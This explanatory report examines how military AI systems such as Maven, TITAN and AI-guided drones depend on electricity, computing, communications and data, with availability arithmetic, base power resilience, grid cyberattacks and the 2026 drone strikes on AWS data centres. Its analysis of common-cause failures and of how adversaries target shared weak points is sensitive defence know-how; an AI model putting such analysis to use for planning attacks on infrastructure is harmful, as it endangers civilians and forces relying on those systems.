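# Vulnerabilities of military AI systems to power loss, supply disruption and hacking, and how they shape operational planning

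## What does a military AI system need in order to work?

A military AI system is a trained model together with the computers, electricity, communications, data and people it needs to do a military task. The task might be picking out vehicles in satellite pictures, drafting a plan for a staff officer, or steering a drone through the last seconds of its flight. The model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it, so the military task depends on everything that computer depends on.

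The numbers in a model come from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them against a large body of examples until the outputs are good enough to use. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually long before any fighting starts. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Each answer takes very little computing by comparison, but it has to arrive when the user needs it, and many answers together can take a lot of computing. During the 38-day American air campaign against Iran in 2026, users of a single Pentagon system consumed about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) on the busiest day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

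A military AI system stops producing results as soon as a force loses the computers that run its models. Losing the means to train has a slower effect, because the force can still use its existing models, though they become outdated. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes American soldiers who noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather shifted and had to go back to its developers to improve it.

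### Where the model runs

The best-documented system that runs in data centres is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have AI scan the drone footage that analysts had been watching for sixteen hours a day. The system now shows drone video, satellite pictures, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly units on one map, marks possible targets, and lets a user choose a weapon, order a strike and follow the result from the same screen. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or proposes options, targets or plans to a human staff.

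*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. They work in the American regional commands, the Joint Staff and allied NATO forces, and since October the system has been open to every Marine Corps command (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days over Iran. These figures come from the Pentagon itself, and anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that it had disclosed little to show Maven moving beyond fragmented deployments.

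A command post nearer the fighting can carry its own computers. The US Army's TITAN is a vehicle-mounted ground station that takes in intelligence from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors, runs AI on board, and gives an analyst a list of likely targets to approve or reject. The Army had ten prototypes when it ordered eight more vehicles in September 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. Part of the award pays the arms maker Anduril to build in the power and cooling equipment, which a truck in a desert would otherwise lack.

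Edge computing means running a model on or near the vehicle, drone or command post that uses it. This lets users keep working when they lose their connection to headquarters. In an Army test described by The Washington Times (2026), testers cut off a rocket artillery company from its headquarters, and the company still shared targeting data among its own launchers. But the model has to run on a much smaller computer. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), an Army project manager says that storage and computing power hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

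A drone or missile can carry a model too. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both armies in Ukraine fly AI-powered drones. In a common arrangement, the operator steers by radio and picks the target, and a small on-board computer flies the final run once the camera has a visual lock. Defence Matters' *Ukraine’s low-cost ‘fire-and-forget’ kit brings autonomy to the FPV battlefield* describes one Ukrainian module that works this way. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* puts the final run at the last 400 to 500 metres, where jamming or terrain often breaks the radio link. The drone still needs a battery, a processor, a clear view, a model that can recognise what the camera shows and, for most of the flight, its operator. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*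 reports that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves.

The Pentagon plans to build computing sites at three scales, according to Stanley's testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train the largest models on classified data. Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to local equipment and dialects. Transportable boxes of up to one megawatt would run models near the front, without an outside connection if necessary.

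### One request, from camera to officer

Suppose an officer wants to know whether missile launchers have moved onto a coast road, and to strike them if they have. To film the road, a drone must be in the right place with fuel, a working camera and tolerable weather. The video then goes by radio to a satellite or ground station and on through military networks to a data centre. Every hop needs power, usable radio spectrum and equipment that nobody has jammed, cut or misconfigured.

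At the data centre, servers store the video and match it with other information about the area. The Maven installation that covers the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The servers need electricity, cooling, chips and storage, and they must be in facilities cleared for secret material, which rules out most of the world's computing capacity. Mazol, the official who gave the user count, told Harper that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

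A vision model now scans the video and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. It will do this well only if its training data included similar launchers, roads and lighting. A language model may summarise older reports about the unit. Few language models run on classified networks. Maven used Anthropic's Claude model, which the Pentagon has since ordered its contractors to remove.

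An analyst then checks the box, a planner compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, a commander approves, and the order goes to a firing unit. Another sensor observes the damage. By this point, the communications links have carried information about the same target at least three times. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) lists what an officer needs just to use the system: an account on SIPRNet (the Pentagon's secret-level network), a registered digital identity, a manual review of the application, training, and contractor staff to call when something breaks.

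A military AI system needs electricity, computing hardware, communications, data, models and services supplied by companies, and trained people. The arithmetic further on leaves out trained people only to keep it short.

### Stopping, misleading, leaking

Computer security specialists divide harm to a system into losses of availability, integrity and confidentiality, and *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) applies this division to military AI. A loss of availability stops the system. For example, logistics software fails and units run short of supplies at a bad moment. A loss of integrity leaves the system running but giving wrong answers, such as labelling friendly troops as hostile or missing a launcher disguised in the imagery. A loss of confidentiality exposes secrets, including the classified material on which some models train. It can also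 cause later errors, since an attacker who knows a model well can work out how to fool it.

For a staff under pressure, a stoppage is often the easiest failure to handle. Everyone can see that the screen is blank, and the unit switches to its fallback, the slower or simpler method it uses when the AI is unavailable or not trusted. Wrong answers are harder to notice because the screen looks normal, and they can occur without an attack. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Breaking Defense does not link that error to Maven, but old data in a fast system would produce the same result.

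Protecting a system against one harm can make another more likely. Keeping Maven on classified networks guards its secrets, but leaves fewer models and data centres that could stand in if the usual ones failed.

### The arithmetic of five needs

Availability, as a number, is the share of time for which a system can do its job. Give each of the five needs an availability of 99%, which means losing it for between three and four days a year. If the system needs all five at once, and they fail independently of each other, the chance that everything works at a given moment is

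0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

or 95.1%. The remaining 4.9% of a year is about 18 days. Five respectable components have made a system that is out of action for two and a half weeks. (If a power cut also takes down the links, two outages fall on the same day and the total comes out slightly better.)

The usual remedy is a second copy of everything. If the copies fail independently, both are down together only 4.9% of 4.9% of the time, or 0.24%, so availability rises to 99.76% and the yearly loss falls to about 21 hours. But two data centres may draw on the same power station, run the same software update or hold contracts with the same supplier. When one event disables several supposedly independent backups at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If a tenth of failures are of this kind, they take down both copies 0.49% of the time, separate failures that happen to overlap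 add about 0.19%, and availability drops to roughly 99.3%.

| Arrangement | Availability | Time lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One need at 99% | 99% | 3.7 days |
| Five needs, all required | 95.1% | 18 days |
| Two full copies, independent | 99.76% | 21 hours |
| Two full copies, a tenth of failures shared | 99.3% | 2.5 days |
| Three full copies, a tenth of failures shared by all | 99.5% | 1.8 days |

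In the last row, a third copy removes most of the remaining loss from coincidental failures but none of the loss from shared failures, so adding more copies cannot bring the total below 1.8 days. After the second copy, money is better spent on making the copies different from each other, with separate power sources, suppliers and cable routes.

The 99% and the tenth are unmeasured round numbers, chosen to illustrate the mechanism. They are optimistic for war because they treat failure as chance. An enemy will look for a weakness that both copies share and strike there, so the fraction of shared failures will depend on what the enemy can do. Data centres are plausible targets. Drones hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), though no public information shows whether those sites were supporting military operations. The enemy also chooses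 when to strike, which matters because a single lost day during an assault could decide its outcome, while eighteen lost days scattered through a year would be a nuisance.

### One system in place of many

By September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, Stanley said in remarks reported in Croxton's (2026) *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. His count was approximate, and in a demonstration that March he had said eight or nine. Maven takes over the tasks of the Command Post Computing Environment, among other programs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. The Army's own new command network also consolidates older systems, using one layer of shared data in place of separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace.

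The gains are large. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Before Maven, people carried detections from one system to the next by hand and could introduce an error at each transfer. Probasco found that in exercises, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, but the difference in staffing is about a hundredfold, so the gain could shrink considerably and still be substantial.

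Consolidation can improve availability. If a strike used to need eight separate systems, each available 99% of the time, the whole chain was up only 92.3% of the time, so a single system at 99% would be more reliable. But its failure would be more disruptive. When one of the eight systems failed, staff lost one view of the battle and could often work around the gap because they were already moving information by hand. When the single system fails, they lose every view at once. A break-in could also do more damage. Maven restricts what each user can see by role and clearance, which limits the damage from one stolen account, but a flaw in the underlying platform would expose far more than a flaw in any of the older systems did. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) suspected that the rush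 to expand Maven had left many such flaws. This is only a suspicion, but no one publicly answered the official's question of how the Pentagon knows the system is secure.

According to Croxton, Maven is also expanding into logistics, readiness and budgeting, so one outage could slow ammunition supply and target selection at the same time. The older methods also become harder to fall back on once nobody uses them. However good their PACE plan (the military's list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods for a task), twenty people cannot do by hand what 2,000 did unless somebody has kept paying for the old tools and making the staff practise with them.

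## What happens when the electricity fails?

A power cut rarely stops a well-equipped data centre immediately. Batteries take over within milliseconds, generators start, and users may never notice. The outage becomes serious when a later step fails, for example if a generator doesn't start or the cooling comes back too late.

### From batteries to restart

A server shuts down if its supply lapses for more than a few hundredths of a second. Data centres therefore put a bank of batteries, the uninterruptible power supply, between the grid and the machines. It typically lasts five to fifteen minutes at full load, which is long enough for working generators to take over. A diesel engine reaches working speed in about ten seconds, and an automatic transfer switch then moves the load onto it. A large site needs several engines and must synchronise them before they take the load. If an engine does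 not start or the switch sticks, the staff have only the remaining battery time to fix the fault or shut the servers down properly.

The batteries usually supply the servers but not the chillers, which draw too much power. The chillers stop when the grid fails and need several minutes to restart once the generators are running. Meanwhile the servers turn all the electricity they use into heat. In a hall with one megawatt of servers and 2,000 cubic metres of air, the air weighs about 2.4 tonnes and absorbs 2.4 megajoules for each degree it warms. A megawatt is one megajoule a second, so if the air took up all the heat, it would warm by a degree every 2.4 seconds. The racks, the floor and the cold water left in the pipes absorb most of the heat, so the staff have minutes to respond. But a densely packed AI hall can still overheat while its batteries are working, and the chips then slow down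 or switch themselves off. For this reason, some operators keep a tank of chilled water and put the pumps on batteries.

Backup generators run only as long as their fuel lasts. Commercial sites commonly store enough for a day or two and have contracts for deliveries, but in a regional blackout hospitals and waterworks need fuel from the same suppliers. Engines that normally run for a few minutes a month may also break down on the third day of continuous use.

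If the servers do go down, a power lapse of a few seconds can easily leave users without the system for an hour. Once power returns, the storage system has to check for half-written data. The network must then restart, followed by the services that verify users' identities, the databases, and finally the application and its models. One stuck service delays everything after it. A system like Maven must also reconnect its data feeds, and analysts need to know which positions on the map date from before the gap.

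### What American bases depend on

American military bases rely "almost exclusively" on the civilian grid, according to Santos's *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026). For a long time they prepared only for short outages. The U.S. Army used to assume that an outage would last two or three days, and often put a generator and a fuel tank beside each key building. That assumption was optimistic, since ice storms left Fort Knox without power for ten days in 2009, according to *Enhancing Readiness* from DVIDS, the military's media service. In 2017 the Army told its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days, and the U.S. Army Reserve's *2020 Army Reserve Energy Action Month Message* (2020) repeats that requirement.

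Congress requires the energy that each base needs for its critical missions to be available at least 99.9% of the time by the end of fiscal year 2030, under section 2920 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations*. The law also lets the Pentagon set stricter levels, up to 99.9999%. The Pentagon did so in *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* (2021), which also made 14 days the default endurance for every service.

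| Required availability | Critical missions | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in a 14-day disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Any (the legal minimum) | 8 h 46 min | 20 min |
| 99.999% | Headquarters, airfields, operational communications | 5 min 15 s | 12 s |
| 99.9999% | Cyber operations, satellite control, missile fields | 31 s | 1 s |

At the strictest level, a single ten-second wait for a generator uses up a third of the year's allowance, so the batteries have to work every time. But all three levels measure only the supply of energy. A headquarters that loses power for one second, four times a year, meets even the 99.9999% standard. If each lapse crashes the servers and restarting them takes an hour, its decision-support system is down for four hours that year and is available to staff 99.95% of the time.

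The law also does not cover privately owned facilities. A base may have excellent backup power while the model its officers use runs in a company's data centre, where only the contract determines how long the generators must be able to run.

Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the fence* (2025) puts bases' average power availability in 2024 at about 99.5%, roughly 0.4 percentage points below the target. At that level, a base goes without power for about 44 hours a year, five times what the target allows. In fiscal year 2021, bases in the United States had over 6,000 energy outages and lost more than 3,000 days of power in total, or around twelve hours per outage. The Navy aimed for no more than two hours of outages a year and had nearly fourteen. These totals cover whole bases, so they overstate how often a headquarters with working generators lost power. The Pentagon's records are also imperfect.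 In February 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon's figures for what extreme weather costs its bases may be incomplete or wrong in some cases.

### Cutting the power on purpose

The best evidence on whether the generators work comes from black start exercises, in which engineers disconnect a base from outside energy before anyone turns on the backup. Each military department must hold these exercises at five or more bases a year through fiscal year 2032.

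*USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* (Gest, 2025) describes problems that Army engineers have found at bases. Some bases had tested their generators every month, as the rules required, by running the engines for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the grid, so nobody had learned which rooms and machines the generator powered. Elsewhere, a small wiring mistake would have cut off a mission in a real outage. Communications towers sometimes lost power, drinking water ran short, and sewage began to overflow. Soldiers also had to leave work when the childcare centre closed, which matters to a headquarters that needs a full night shift of analysts.

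The exercises also expose problems with transfer switches, fuelling, control systems and load sharing between generators, according to the Atlantic Council. Nearly all of these are steps in the sequence above. Jack Beverly, who manages the Army programme, told Gest that most of the faults are easy to fix once found, and several funded projects at Fort Hood came directly out of an exercise.

The endurance standard is 14 days, but by law an exercise may last no more than five, so no exercise tests the last nine. Engine wear, dirty fuel and missed deliveries are most likely in those nine days.

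Santos interviewed 26 people in defence, energy and government, and their accounts suggest why such faults persist. Leaders tend to assume that every base has enough backup generation, but some missions have no working backup, and the person in charge of energy often has another job. Bases are also reluctant to report a shortage because doing so would reveal a weakness. The sample is small and built around a case study of Michigan, but the accounts fit what the engineers found when they opened the breakers.

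### Hackers and the grid

Storms and old equipment can cause outages, but an enemy can also cut the power at a time of its choosing. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers while the operators watched. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The intruders had also interfered with the backup power in the distributors' control rooms. A year later, malware built for grid equipment cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

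Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, carried out both attacks. In October 2022 it tripped substation breakers during a mass missile strike on Ukrainian cities, as Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) recounts, and then used software to wipe computers. On 29 December 2025, attackers whom Polish officials linked to Russia got into control equipment at about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland, and into a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating and nobody lost electricity.

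These attacks caused short outages or none. A base with working generators and a few days of fuel would have outlasted all of them. Preparation for a later attack is the bigger worry. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American infrastructure, including on Guam, where the United States has major air and naval bases. American security agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the intruders stayed for more than 300 days. The agencies did not blame Volt Typhoon for any blackout. If their judgement is right, the first blackout would come at the start of a war, when an hour spent restarting systems would do the most harm to a staff's work.

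Crews can close a breaker in minutes, but physical damage takes longer to repair. The Atlantic Council estimates that replacing a failed large component of the American grid could take three to five years. Fourteen days of fuel would not last until power returned unless the utility could route power around the damage.

### The lights in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise", and former officials quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) saw signs of a military cyber operation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said Cyber Command and Space Command had been "layering different effects" as the force approached. Unnamed officials later told The New York Times that a cyberattack had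 turned off the lights and disrupted air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

The physical evidence suggests that the outages had a simpler cause than a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of heavy damage at at least three substations, including bullet holes, burning equipment and leaking oil. A monitoring group confirmed the locations. Grid specialists who studied the images said this damage alone could explain the outages. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack on the grid when CyberScoop published the article.

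Accounts of the blackout's size and length conflict. Ars Technica's *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026) relays the officials' account that most residents lost power for a few minutes and some neighbourhoods near the raided base lost it for three days. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team was working in the country, told CyberScoop that only a few areas lost power, some for minutes and others for a couple of hours.

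Both kinds of attack may have happened. Outages of a few minutes are consistent with someone opening breakers remotely, and outages of hours or days with wrecked substations, but public evidence establishes only the physical damage. Venezuela's grid was also unusually weak. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that a single dam supplies 70 to 80% of the country's electricity and that the grid had been failing for years, so the raid is little guide to how a well-maintained grid would hold up. It does illustrate that a short outage may be enough for an attacker. The Americans had to confuse the defenders for only a few hours, and a command post whose generator failed to start would have been unable to follow events during that time.

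### Computing on a battery

Away from a base, all power comes from batteries or fuel that somebody has carried there. Running AI on a drone shortens its flight time, which is the energy in the battery divided by the power drawn. A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery that needs 200 watts to hover can stay up for half an hour.

| On board | Power drawn | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI computer | 200 W | 30.0 min |
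| 15 W computer | 215 W | 27.9 min |
| 60 W computer | 260 W | 23.1 min |
| 15 W computer that adds a tenth to the drone's weight | 246 W | 24.4 min |

The last row accounts for the added weight. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so a drone that is 10% heavier needs about 15% more power. In this example, carrying the small computer shortens the flight more than running it does.

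The two computers match real products. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a module for robots and drones, launched with a 15-watt limit, and the larger Jetson AGX Orin can draw 60 watts. The imaginary drone's power draw is a little high. DJI's Mavic 3, a small camera drone common in Ukraine, has a 77 watt-hour battery and hovers for up to 40 minutes by its maker's figures, which implies a draw of about 115 watts. Even ignoring the computers' weight, the smaller one would cut that time to 35 minutes and the larger one to 26. A given computer takes a larger share of the battery on a smaller drone.

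The drain on the battery helps explain why so many Ukrainian drones use AI only for the final approach. At 20 metres a second, the last 500 metres take 25 seconds, and a 15-watt computer uses a tenth of a watt-hour in that time, a thousandth of the battery. If the drone had to search for targets by itself, the computer would run for the whole flight.

A command post that runs an AI server on a generator needs a steady supply of diesel. Nvidia's DGX H100, a widely used server with eight AI chips, is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. A server that draws 10 kilowatts uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day. A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a generator turns about a third of that into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about 0.3 litres and the server needs 72 litres a day. If cooling adds 40%, which is plausible in a hot place, the total is about 100 litres (five jerrycans) a day,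 or about 1,400 litres over two weeks.

A staff can manage that for one server, but the Pentagon is planning transportable boxes of up to one megawatt. At full power, a box would burn 7,200 litres of fuel a day, about three-quarters of what the Army's standard tactical fuel truck carries. A truck would have to make the trip to the front every day at risk of attack, and the generators' heat and noise would help the enemy find the site. A unit that bought an AI system to depend less on distant data centres would therefore depend more on fuel deliveries by road.

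### Smaller models

Engineers can reduce the power a model needs by shrinking it. Quantisation stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits, pruning removes the numbers that contribute least, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

Quantisation reduces the memory and power a language model needs by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion numbers, stored in the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That requires two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, each drawing up to 700 watts. At 4 bits per number, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits in the 64 gigabytes of a Jetson AGX Orin, which draws 60 watts. However, the computer must read through the entire model to write each token, and the Jetson reads only about 205 gigabytes a second, which limits it to roughly six tokens a second for one user. The two larger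 chips could manage nearly fifty with the uncompressed version. Six tokens a second is tolerable for summarising a single message, but too slow for a hundred reports during an attack.

Accuracy also falls, by an amount that depends on how much engineers shrink the model. Storing its numbers in 8 bits usually makes no noticeable difference. With 4 bits, a large language model typically loses a point or two on standard tests, and below that errors increase quickly. Switching to a smaller vision model reduces accuracy more. The largest version of YOLO11, a family of object detectors popular on small computers, has 57 million numbers and scores 54.7 out of 100 for accuracy on a standard set of everyday photographs. The smallest version has 2.6 million numbers and scores 39.5.

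Compression tends to reduce a model's accuracy more on rare and unusual images, such as a launcher under a camouflage net, than on common ones. A unit that approves the compressed model on its average score could therefore find that it still recognises trucks well but has become much worse at recognising the camouflaged launchers it was needed for. The unit has to test the compressed model itself on the difficult targets.

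### Microgrids

Permanent sites have more choices. A microgrid links a base's generators, batteries and solar panels so that they can supply the base without the outside grid. When the grid fails, a breaker at the main substation opens and isolates the base. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Integrating Backup Generators as a Virtual Power Plant* describes how designated generators start first and set the voltage and frequency, before the others synchronise and take up load. Because the generators are linked, the failure of one no longer cuts power to the building beside it, and the base can turn off less important loads, such as the laundry, to keep the servers running.

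Generators that used to be separate now depend on the same controller and wiring, which creates a new risk of common-cause failure. A software fault or an intruder in the controller could take down all of them. Bases can limit this risk by making sure staff can still start each important generator by hand and connect it to its own building, and by practising the procedure.

Microgrids are also expensive. The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2025) prices a power plant and microgrid at $25 million for Travis Air Force Base in California, $124 million for Cape Cod Space Force Station and $147 million for the Marine air station at Iwakuni in Japan. The programme's whole request for fiscal year 2026 was $723 million for 14 projects. At that pace, it would pay for about 70 projects between 2026 and 2030, while the military has several hundred bases.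 Other budgets contribute, but the Atlantic Council reports that money for maintenance often goes to more urgent needs, so bases run equipment until it fails.

Stored diesel is more practical for a headquarters than for a large AI data centre. Running a 10-megawatt centre, the size of the Pentagon's planned regional centres, for fourteen days would take about a million litres. A 100-megawatt national centre would need ten million, enough to fill over a thousand of the Army's fuel trucks. It therefore makes sense to back up only part of the load. A force can pause the training of AI models for two weeks with little harm, so the fuel should go to the few inference tasks that cannot wait.

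### Small reactors

Nuclear microreactors could remove the need for fuel deliveries. The company BWXT is building the Pentagon's transportable prototype, Project Pele, for testing at Idaho National Laboratory. It would supply 1.5 megawatts, enough for one of the large transportable boxes. The Pentagon valued BWXT's contract at about $300 million in 2022. The American Nuclear Society's *Project Pele progress* gives a new operating date of 2028, three years behind schedule. Nuclear Engineering International adds that the reactor should then run for at least three years in Idaho, so this unit will not power a command post before 2031.

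The Army's Janus programme is intended to supply permanent bases with nuclear microreactors. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies and offered them up to $2.2 billion over five years, to be paid only as they reach technical goals, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). It eventually expects to have more than 20 reactors. Power Magazine's *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program* gives the details for each site.

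| Base | Company | Electrical output | First power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Benning | Radiant | Three units of 1 MW | 2028 target |
| Fort Bragg | Antares | Three units of 0.1 to 1 MW | 2028 target |
| Fort Campbell | BWXT | 20 MW | Early 2030s |
| Fort Hood | General Atomics | About 5 MW, up to 20 MW | Not disclosed |
| Fort Drum | Westinghouse | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A presidential order requires at least one Army reactor to be running on a base by 30 September 2028. Jeff Waksman, the Army official in charge, called the schedule "aggressive but plausible" and said that the five companies will "definitely" not all meet it. World Nuclear News' *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment* reports that a demonstration reactor from Antares achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in June. That is encouraging but still a long way from years of steady output. In August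 no microreactor was supplying the American commercial grid, according to PBS's *Army to build microreactors at 5 bases*.

Waksman conceded that "nobody knows what these microreactors are going to cost". He warned against dividing the $2.2 billion by the number of reactors, because the first unit of a new design costs more than later ones. He also expects private investors to put in most of the money. The reactors need uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary power stations, and Waksman said that supplying more than 20 reactors could strain limited American stocks, Utility Dive reports.

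The bases will stay on the grid even with reactors, which will cover only part of their demand. The reactors' main advantage over diesel generators is that they run all the time. A fault in a generator that starts twice a year can go unnoticed for months, but staff notice at once when a reactor that powers the base every day stops. Westinghouse's design is meant to run for eight years without refuelling. Three one-megawatt units could power a headquarters and its servers through a very long blackout, and the reactor at Fort Campbell could power a regional AI centre. A national training centre would need five reactors the size of Fort Campbell's.

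### Competing with data centres for power

While the military tries to secure its electricity supply, commercial AI is taking up much of the new power. For example, data centres planned in PJM, the regional market that serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., total 48.5 gigawatts, roughly 30% of the market's 2025 summer peak, according to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). The region also holds 55% of the country's titanium capacity and half of its aluminium capacity, which arms makers would need in a long war.

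Some of those data centres will never be built. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project, so forecasts can count it more than once. PJM buys capacity up to three years ahead to meet forecast demand, and customers pay for that capacity even if the demand never appears. The market's independent monitor calculated that taking data centres out of the forecast would have cut the cost of the 2027/28 auction from $16.4 billion to about $9.9 billion. Santos reports that when electricity prices rise, bases have to take the money from other parts of their budgets. Generator testing and repairs are obvious candidates for cuts.

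The Pentagon has an interest on both sides of this competition, because it also uses models trained in commercial data centres. In June 2026 a lawsuit threatened to close a Mississippi power plant that supplies the data centres of xAI, the maker of the Grok model. Terrill (2026) reports in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, filed a statement in support of the plant. Stanley wrote that Grok runs inside Maven and that American forces had used it while striking 2,000 targets in the first four days over Iran. He argued that without the plant xAI would have less capacity to train future versions of Grok, and that the Pentagon's ability to keep pace with its adversaries would suffer.

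## What happens when a data centre is bombed?

Batteries and generators keep a data centre running when the grid fails, but they are beside the servers, so one explosion can disable both. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS rents out computing to companies and governments. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, when it hit something nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls the strikes perhaps the first attack on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict.

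### From sparks to permanent loss

AWS reported that objects struck one of the UAE buildings at 4:30 pm Dubai time, "creating sparks and fire". Firefighters then cut power to the building and its generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, so stored diesel could not have kept the servers running. AWS later listed structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires.

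AWS's early estimates of the recovery time in Bahrain were far too short. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's status messages. On the morning of 2 March, AWS expected recovery to take "many hours". Five hours later it expected at least a day, because engineers had to repair the building, cooling and power and check that the site was safe to work in. By the following day it was urging customers to move out of the region. The system never came back, so a headquarters that planned around the first estimate would have waited in vain.

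Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours. The attacks then resumed. The table separates facts established by AWS or its service record from claims by Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

| 2026 | Established | Claimed by Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Direct hits on two UAE sites; damage from a near miss in Bahrain | The strikes were to identify what the sites did for enemy forces |
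| April | A second group of Bahrain data centres fails and AWS's whole Bahrain region goes offline | A strike "destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain centre |
| July | No visible change in service | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain |
| 15 September | AWS says it cannot recover some customers' data | |

The April claim comes from Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). It fits the date of the outage, but Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. The July claim followed the collapse of a ceasefire, and Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified it. Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that satellite pictures showed damage at two sites, but not how severe it was. The damage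 hardly mattered to users by then because Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not restore data customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three parts of its UAE region. This loss was more serious than an outage, although most customers had already restored their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers lost it.

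### Why three zones were not enough

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a failure in one zone should not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones and is designed to keep working if one fails. The March strikes disabled two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*.

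Losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first. Suppose a region has three zones that can each do 100 units of work, and its customers need 200. With all three running, each uses two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can still meet all the demand, but only by running at full capacity. If two fail, the last zone can meet only half the demand.

Storage has a similar threshold. Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies agree, which keeps the copies consistent. With two zones gone, such a database stops accepting changes even though the third copy is intact. AWS engineers spent the first days rewriting software so that its main storage and database services could work with what was left. The third UAE zone was running normally, but some services there were still impaired because they relied on the damaged zones.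 In September AWS listed that zone among those it was still working to recover.

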